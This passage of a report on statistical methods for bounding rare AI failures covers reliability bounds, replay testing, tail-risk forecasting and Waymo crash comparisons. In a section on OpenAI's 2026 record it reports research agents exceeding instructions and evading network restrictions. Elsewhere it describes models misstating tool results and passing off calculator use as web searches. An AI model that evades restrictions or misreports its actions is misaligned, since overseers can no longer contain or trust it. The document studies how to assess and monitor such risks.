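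An agent's memory files grow over time, so its later sessions may not be comparable to its earlier ones. If the sample log's agents kept a memory for each account, the cautious choice would be to count each account's whole history as one run. The log would then contain 20,000 clean runs, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000 runs. Each run would be 500 sessions long, so the log would contain no evidence about an account's 501st session.

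### When the mix of tasks changes

If the release stays the same but people use it for a different mix of tasks, an assessor can recalculate the overall failure rate. The assessor multiplies each task type's new share of sessions by that type's failure rate, then adds the results.

Suppose 8 million of the sample log's sessions were writing tasks, with 100 moderate failures, and 2 million were coding tasks, with 400. The failure rates are 1 in 80,000 for writing and 1 in 5,000 for coding. If coding grows from a fifth of sessions to half, the overall rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 9,400, although the system has not changed.

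A clean log needs a different calculation, because there are no failures to divide among the tasks. The log is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any combination of rates that would have produced three failures or fewer on average. In the worst case, all three expected failures belong to the type of task whose share grows most relative to its past use. The bound is therefore

3 × (future share of sessions) / (past number of sessions)

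for whichever type gives the largest result. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the log's sessions dealt with doses of medicine. If a hospital joined and such sessions became 10% of use, the bound on the overall rate would be 3 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 3 in 100,000. That is 100 times the bound for the old mix.

If the old log contains no sessions of some type, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. If 1% of future sessions will be of that type, all of them could fail, so the log cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 100. The operator needs tests or new sessions of that type.

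Broad categories can hide such gaps. A log may contain a million "medical questions" but none about doses for newborns. Reweighting by category is valid only if the new requests within each category are as difficult as the old ones.

### Assuming the new system is no worse

Assessors often have reason to believe that a change made failures less likely, but cannot be sure. In 2020, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues studied how to assess software that is thought to be better than the version it replaces. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar approach to a driverless car that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer.

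Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. In the numerical example, the assessor makes three assumptions about the probability of failure per driving scenario:

- There is an 80% chance that it is at most 1 in 10,000 in winter.
- There is an 80% chance that it is at most 1 in 10,000 in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that it is no higher in summer than in winter.

The third assumption is based on how often adverse scenarios occur, such as rain or heavy traffic in poor light. They make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. If all the risk came from those scenarios, and each was equally dangerous in both seasons, the summer rate would be about a third lower than the winter rate. These percentages make the assumption plausible, but the 90% figure was not calculated from them.

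The assessor wants to claim that the summer probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 in this claim after 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that about 120 more clean summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount.

These figures seem too high for the stated assumptions. The following set of beliefs satisfies all three:

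| Belief | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

An assessor with these beliefs would have a confidence of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. The lowest confidence the assumptions allow cannot be higher than 0.847, so the winter record adds about two percentage points instead of more than five. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so the cause of the difference is hard to find.

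On either set of figures, winter driving can provide only limited evidence about summer, because a clean winter record does not rule out a high failure rate in summer if summer is worse. More winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt behind the third assumption. Only summer driving or a better comparison of the two seasons can do that.

The example changes the car's environment but not its software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates and retraining to future work, so an AI operator cannot apply their exchange rate to a new model. The comparison is also harder for a model. Weather records show how much less often it rains in summer, but there is no comparable measure of how many dangerous behaviours retraining has removed or added.

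Other work on driverless cars covers changes to the vehicle. Salako and Muhammad cite one paper that uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. Another adds some prior confidence that the system is free of faults, and finds that operation before the change can strengthen a safety claim when data from after it are scarce. That prior confidence is hard to justify for a language model.

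### Reliability growth and the worst-case bound

If engineers repair faults as they find them, an assessor can apply a reliability growth model to the history of old releases. In one of the simplest such models, every fault contributes equally to the failure rate and each repair permanently removes one. If the rate falls from 10 failures per thousand hours to 9 and then 8 after two repairs, the model implies that eight faults remain.

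Suppose the sample log's five releases had 160, 120, 90, 70 and 60 moderate failures. A growth model might predict about 50 for the sixth. But with nine times the variance of independent failures, a count of 60 has a standard error of about 23, so the last few declines could be due to chance. The prediction also assumes that the sixth release will differ from the fifth as the fifth did from the fourth. The model can't extrapolate a trend for critical failures, because every release had zero.

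Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a bound that does not depend on a trend. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults, and fault *i* causes failures at a rate of λᵢ per session. Engineers remove each fault completely the first time it causes a failure. After *T* sessions, the fault is still there with probability e^(−λᵢ*T*), so the failure rate to expect from it is

λᵢe^(−λᵢ*T*)

A fault with a high rate has probably caused a failure already, so engineers have removed it. A fault with a very low rate may remain, but it adds little risk. The expression is largest in between, at λᵢ = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*). Since no fault can contribute more than this, the expected failure rate from all *N* faults is at most

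*N*/(e*T*)

With 30 faults and 2 million sessions, the bound is 30/(2.718 × 2,000,000), or about 55 in 10 million. This is a limit on the expected failure rate, not a 95% upper bound, so it can't be compared directly with one.

For a release with 2 million clean sessions, the rule of three gives a more useful figure, 15 in 10 million. The worst-case bound is more useful when failures have occurred, because the operator can keep counting exposure after each repair instead of starting again. If the five releases differed only by repairs, *T* would be 10 million and the bound would be 11 in 10 million, even if engineers had found and fixed several critical faults. Ladkin and Littlewood cite later papers, Bishop (2002) and Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), that also derive worst-case figures from a program's operating history.

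Missed failures weaken the bound, because engineers can't repair a fault they haven't noticed. If the monitor catches each failure with probability 60%, independently of the others, a fault survives with probability e^(−0.6λᵢ*T*). The bound for 2 million sessions then rises from 55 in 10 million to 92 in 10 million.

Retraining a model breaks most of the assumptions. It can create new faults, and *T* is zero for each of them. It can also change how often the old faults cause failures, and it may suppress a bad answer to one wording of a request without removing the tendency behind it. One new fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 sessions would add 18 times the risk allowed by the whole bound of 55 in 10 million. The starting number of faults is also doubtful. Engineers can estimate it for ordinary software from the software's size and from earlier projects, but there is no accepted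 way to count the faults in a trained model.

The assumptions are more reasonable for ordinary code around the model. If engineers correct a faulty permission check and change nothing else, the repair probably removes one fault, and they can test whether it created another.

### Growing the exposure in stages

An operator who cannot justify reusing the old record can release the new system to a few people first and expand as clean sessions accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a version of this for driverless cars. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the lowest chance that the next limited period will pass without a failure. Early stages are small enough to contain the risk, and each clean stage raises that minimum for the next one.

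A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a release's critical-failure rate is too low to matter, and has no view about the rate otherwise. Before the release has any record, the chance that its first batch of sessions goes well could be as low as 90%, because the assessor cannot rule out a system that always fails.

Once the first batch has gone well, a system that always fails is no longer possible. Let *y* be the chance that a system in the doubtful 10% would have survived that batch. The chance that a second batch of the same size also goes well is

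(0.9 + 0.1*y*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*y*)

The worst value of *y* is about 0.49, which gives 97.4%. If the second batch were nine times as large as the first, the worst case would be 92.9%. An operator that started with 10,000 sessions and doubled the total at each stage would reach 10 million after ten more stages.

Releasing in stages lets the operator stop at the first failure, when fewer people are using the system, but it does not make the release safer. With the flat prior used earlier, an operator can be 95% confident that a stage will pass without a failure if it increases total exposure by one nineteenth. Doubling the exposure would take about 14 such stages, and the chance of getting through all of them without a failure would still be only about 50%.

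Releasing a changed system to 1% of traffic first can greatly reduce the harm from a bad release. If the critical-failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the sample log's service would have about 67 critical failures on the first day at full traffic, but probably one or none at 1%. However, a day at 1% of traffic is only about 670 sessions, so a fault that causes one failure in a million would almost certainly go undetected.

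The users in the early stages also need to resemble later users. Employees and volunteers may make easier requests or forgive mistakes that customers would report. Assigning a random share of ordinary sessions to the new release avoids this problem, but it exposes people who did not choose to take part.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had found no real conversation at the highest severity level in five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Over the following months, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, including later research models, had exceeded their instructions or evaded technical restrictions.

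The company responded with several pauses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks and later restored limited access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it planned to release. Another incident, on 20 September, led OpenAI to stop the affected training run and then pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

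These events show why the March record could not be carried over to the later models, though they do not show that the record was wrong. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction. The long-running model often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way around the restriction. The record of the earlier models contained little or none of this behaviour, so reweighting it could not have produced a failure rate for the behaviour.

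Persistence also complicates the claim that a new model is no worse. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to take a harmful action at each step, but works for 20 times as many steps per session. If such actions are rare, the share of sessions with a harmful action rises about tenfold. An assessor who compared only the rates per step would conclude that the new model was safer.

OpenAI also wrote in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools. A clean record from monitored coding agents cannot support a claim about unmonitored activity.

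In the September incident, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A barrier that weaker models never got past may not hold against a stronger one, so old sessions behind the same barrier are poor evidence about a new model.

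The same caution applies to using the incidents as evidence about OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that research settings differ from the settings where customers use released models, and that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A failure rate for research runs would therefore not apply to customers' sessions.

OpenAI turned the long-running model's old failures into new evaluations and replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays could not reproduce every failure exactly, because the model's behaviour varies and engineers could only partly reconstruct the original conditions. The replays also tested the safeguards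 only on problems that OpenAI already knew about.

In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not say how many sessions those weeks contained, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion. In September, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

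OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it acknowledges that the arguments in such documentation are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That complexity also makes it hard to argue that an older model's record applies to a more capable one.

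## Estimating failures of kinds not yet seen

An assessor can sometimes use a log to estimate how common unseen kinds of failure are, but not to learn what they are. The simplest method uses the kinds of failure that occurred only once in the log.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose reviewers sort the sample log's 500 moderate failures into kinds, such as sending an invoice to the wrong customer, and find that 25 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of failures, which gives 25/500, or 5%. The log has 50 moderate failures per million sessions, so about 2.5 per million sessions would be of kinds not yet in the log.

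We can see why this works by removing each failure from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 499. For 25 of the 500 failures it does not, so 5% of failures would have been new to a log almost as long as this one. If a session fails in way *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* sessions is Σ*np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected probability that the next session fails in an unseen way is Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by *n* gives almost exactly the second, however many kinds there are. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

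The estimate is fairly rough because so few kinds occurred only once. If 12 other kinds occurred exactly twice, the standard error is √(25 + 2 × 12)/500, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 1.1 to 3.9 new-kind failures per million sessions.

Over the next 10 million sessions, the operator should therefore expect about 25 failures of kinds that the log does not contain. The method does not estimate how serious they will be. A first critical failure would probably be of a new kind, but the Good-Turing estimate cannot improve the bound on critical failures. In the ideal case, the rule of three bounds their rate at 3 in 10 million sessions, well below the 25 in 10 million estimated for all new kinds.

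Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treated each path through the software as a species and each input as a captured animal. In a test of an image-processing library, 447 paths had occurred only once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library. Böhme argued that the chance of a crash was therefore at most the chance of a new path, because any crash would count as something new.

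That bound is valid but loose. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a bound about 30 times lower from the same 24 hours. The method is more useful for deciding whether testing has stopped uncovering new behaviour. An AI operator could use it this way by counting the sequences of tool calls that an agent has made only once.

### What distorts the estimate

Bursts can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the faulty update caused 400 of the 500 failures, all of one kind, and the 25 one-off kinds were among the other 100. The formula counts the update's kind as seen 400 times, although it arrived in a single event. If we count events instead of failures, 26 of the 101 events were the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 26%. Those 26 events produced 425 failures, which raises the estimate from 2.5 to 42.5 new-kind failures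 per million sessions. The higher figure is very uncertain too, because the increase comes entirely from the update.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) examines tests that count pieces of code instead of whole paths. One input that enters a rarely used part of a program may run dozens of pieces for the first time, and the usual formula counts each as a separate discovery. A reviewer who gives one AI failure several labels creates the same problem.

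The estimate depends heavily on how reviewers define a kind. If they treat every failure as unique, all 500 kinds occur once and the estimate is 100%. If they use only three broad categories, it is probably zero. Even experts disagree about such groupings. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomists correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time. An operator can reasonably group failures by the repair they need, as long as reviewers adopt that rule before they count.

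The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the monitor never catches, because it never appears in the log. Böhme describes a similar limit in fuzzing, comparing a fuzzer's restricted range to a net that cannot trap animals smaller than its mesh.

Finally, the formula assumes that each kind's probability stays the same. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and build on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the chance of discovering a particular error therefore rises during the test, and proposed estimators that account for this. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), that work showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. The assumption can also fail for an AI service, because attackers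 build on what has worked before and a new release can change every probability at once.

### Inference from near misses

Another approach is to estimate the number of serious failures from the number of minor ones. In the 1930s, the safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, a pattern known as the safety triangle.

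Applying those ratios to the sample log shows how little they can be trusted outside their original setting. If moderate failures correspond to minor injuries, the log should contain about 17 critical failures on average, but it has none. If they correspond to near misses, it should contain about 1.7 on average, and there would be a 19% chance of seeing none. Assuming that critical failures are independent and the monitor catches them all, their absence from the log rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 167 moderate failures, but it sets no lower limit on the rate.

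Workplace data also give little support for a fixed ratio. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied markedly among emergency-department visits and medication errors, and judged that the principle has a "dubious logical foundation". Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separated the idea of a fixed ratio from the idea that minor and severe events have similar causes. They used records from more than 25,000 mining sites. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, they wanted to know whether near misses and lesser injuries affect the number of deaths at a site over time. *The “Safety Triangle”* (2018) concludes that the theory is useful but complicated.

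The inference is much stronger when minor and serious failures share a cause, because the assessor can work out what turns one into the other. Suppose 40 of the 500 moderate failures were mistaken deletions that staff reversed from a backup, and 1 account in 200 has no backup. The expected number of permanent deletions is then 40/200, or 0.2 per 10 million sessions. The operator would need 150 million clean sessions to support a rate that low from clean sessions alone.

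The calculation assumes that missing backups are independent of the deletions, so it would be worthless if the agent deleted the backup along with the records. It also covers only one way a critical failure can happen and doesn't use the other 460 moderate failures. If engineers fixed the 300 of those that involved the wrong currency, the count of moderate failures would fall by 60%, but the risk of permanent deletion would stay the same. An operator who assumed a fixed ratio of critical to moderate failures would wrongly report that the service had become much safer.

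### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A log may not show that a request can cause a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand attempts, a log with one attempt will almost certainly show a safe answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to forecast failures in much larger samples than they had tested.

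They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate *p* for each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, fit a straight line, and extend it to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use.

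The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. Then −ln *p* has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

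For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a broader comparison with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

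The largest samples in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. Forecasting the sample log's 10 million sessions from 1,000 scored requests would be a ten-thousandfold extrapolation. The operator would do better to score at least 10,000 requests.

#### Measuring the probabilities more cheaply

A single fixed sentence does not represent all harmful answers well, but estimating the probability of any harmful answer can take thousands of samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. It then weights each answer to correct for the change, so an answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling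 with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model and concentrates on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each request only once can miss much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a plain rewording raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

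Scores from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. But the split was random, and with 25 versions of each request, nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

#### What breaks the extrapolation

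In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two ways the forecast of Jones and colleagues can fail. The true relationship may curve away from the forecast's line, or requests in deployment may include a rare, risky kind absent from the test set. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic.

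They also built an example of the second problem, in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts used an unusually effective attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The highest scores in the test set came from ordinary attacks, so extrapolating from them could not predict the result of the unusual one. Schwarzer and Niekum concluded that if common requests carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can fix this. They instead trained the model to make its risk more predictable, which cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They tested this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

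Failures with a separate cause are the hardest to forecast. No set of scores from a correctly configured server would have predicted Claude's routing error in 2025. An agent may also have almost no tendency to delete customer records until an engineer connects its "archive" command to the wrong function. The forecast would then be wrong even though every earlier score was accurate. An assessor can therefore use the line to forecast more of the same behaviour from the same source of requests, but needs other evidence to rule out a separate cause.

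### Replaying past conversations on a new model

An operator can look for new failures before a release by having the new model reply to old conversations. Researchers at OpenAI described an early form of this method in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later tested how well the method predicts failure rates. They took ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations.

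Replayed conversations do not look like tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model classified as tests about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional test sessions. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to distort the results.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases. Their most careful forecast was for GPT-5.4. They revised it after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

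| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search, was 21 times too low. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled. Over all 20 categories, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They did better among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight.

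Most of the largest errors arose because the replay system differed from the real service. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can reduce such differences, but this is harder for agents because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in internal coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

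Replaying old sessions on a new release could reduce the need to start a new record each time. If the sample log's operator replayed all 10 million sessions on a sixth release and found no critical failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the critical failure rate before any customer used the release. This assumes that replay produces critical failures at the same rate as real use. If replay understated them by the same factor as it understated calculator hacking, the bound would be 63 in 10 million.

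The method can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. In a retrospective check, an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they could claim to detect only those that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies, and that claim assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared ten times.

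Finding rarer failures requires replaying far more conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million replayed ones (the chance is about 10%). They also replayed only one reply per conversation, so they would miss harm that builds up as a user responds to the new model. The ChatGPT study excluded file attachments, business accounts and coding agents, so its rates do not cover those uses.

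Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the uneven sample, much as Pinterest's auditors do. Finding rare failures would then take fewer replays, if old conversations can trigger them. The method would not find a kind of harm that a new tool makes possible, because no earlier user could have asked for it.

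## What the road record of driverless cars has shown

Driverless cars have the largest public operating record of any AI application. US companies must report crashes to a regulator, miles driven are a reasonably clear measure of exposure, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. The record provides strong evidence for some safety claims but almost none for others.

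### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would take about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

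Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

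The figure of 275 million miles holds only if the cars and their driving conditions stay the same. In a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini called this "invariance in a system and the way it is used" and defended the conclusion under that assumption. The calculation also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. The human benchmark covers all roads and motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and increase the number of miles needed.

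### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its public safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives some of the results, with intervals that assume crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly.

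| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79 to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77 to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85 to 99% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer | 94 to 98% fewer |
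| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84 to 97% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer | 36 to 58% fewer |
| Airbag deployed, head-on crash | 9 | 13 | 31% fewer | 68% fewer to 31% more |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of its remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, for which the improvement is much smaller than for crashes at intersections. Head-on crashes are too rare to support a conclusion.

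The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, close to the current figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper by the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The overall reduction has stayed about the same since then, while the distance has grown nearly fortyfold.

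Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which appears on its page as a 100% reduction. But at the human rate, its 8.6 million miles there would have produced only about two such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none.

### How Waymo chooses the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The traffic estimates are annual averages, so Waymo cannot use them to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

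Adjusting for location matters because human crash rates vary so much between cities. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the estimated 841 injury crashes avoided. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 76% instead of 82%.

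People often don't report minor crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate by nearly half, based on a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

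Waymo's count of serious injuries could also be too low. The company requests police reports only for crashes that its initial report to the regulator classed as serious or fatal, and marks the outcome as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report. A crash first reported as moderate might therefore be missing from the count even if the police recorded a serious injury. Even if there had been ten serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would still be 83%.

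Each crash in US police data involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so a company that counts its own crashed vehicles per mile also has to compare that rate with crashed vehicles per mile in the police data. Comparing it with crashes per mile would make the company's cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers using events that are defined differently. It divides incidents from a public AI database by the miles that companies reported driving in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. This makes driverless cars look only about 20% better, but the paper advises caution because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and some happened outside California.

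Insurance data avoid the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among all drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so new vehicles explain little of the difference.

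### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths, and a single death raises it to 435 million. At the average US death rate, a fleet would have about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and a fleet twice as safe would still have a 77% chance of at least one. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for cars that mostly drive on city streets in five areas.

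Zhao and colleagues objected that Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know before road testing begins. With strong prior confidence, their conservative Bayesian method cut the requirement to 69 million miles without a death. It also covers records with deaths. After *k* deaths in *n* miles, the lowest confidence in the claim is

θ*L*(*x*₁) / [θ*L*(*x*₁) + (1 − θ)*L*(*x*₃)], where *L*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

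Here θ is the initial confidence that the rate meets the engineering goal, *x*₁ is the rate within the goal that makes the record least likely, and *x*₃ is the rate above the claimed bound that makes the record most likely.

The assessor must also state the lowest death rate that is physically possible, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example. A car with a rate near that would almost never have a death within a billion miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car's rate is much higher. By their formula, the assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.6 billion miles after one death. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹¹ instead, the figure would be about 710 million miles.

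Earlier evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably if nobody dies and lengthen it if someone does. Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating the trend in how often human test drivers take over from the software. They consider it useful for planning but don't treat it as direct evidence of safety.

### Many releases in one average

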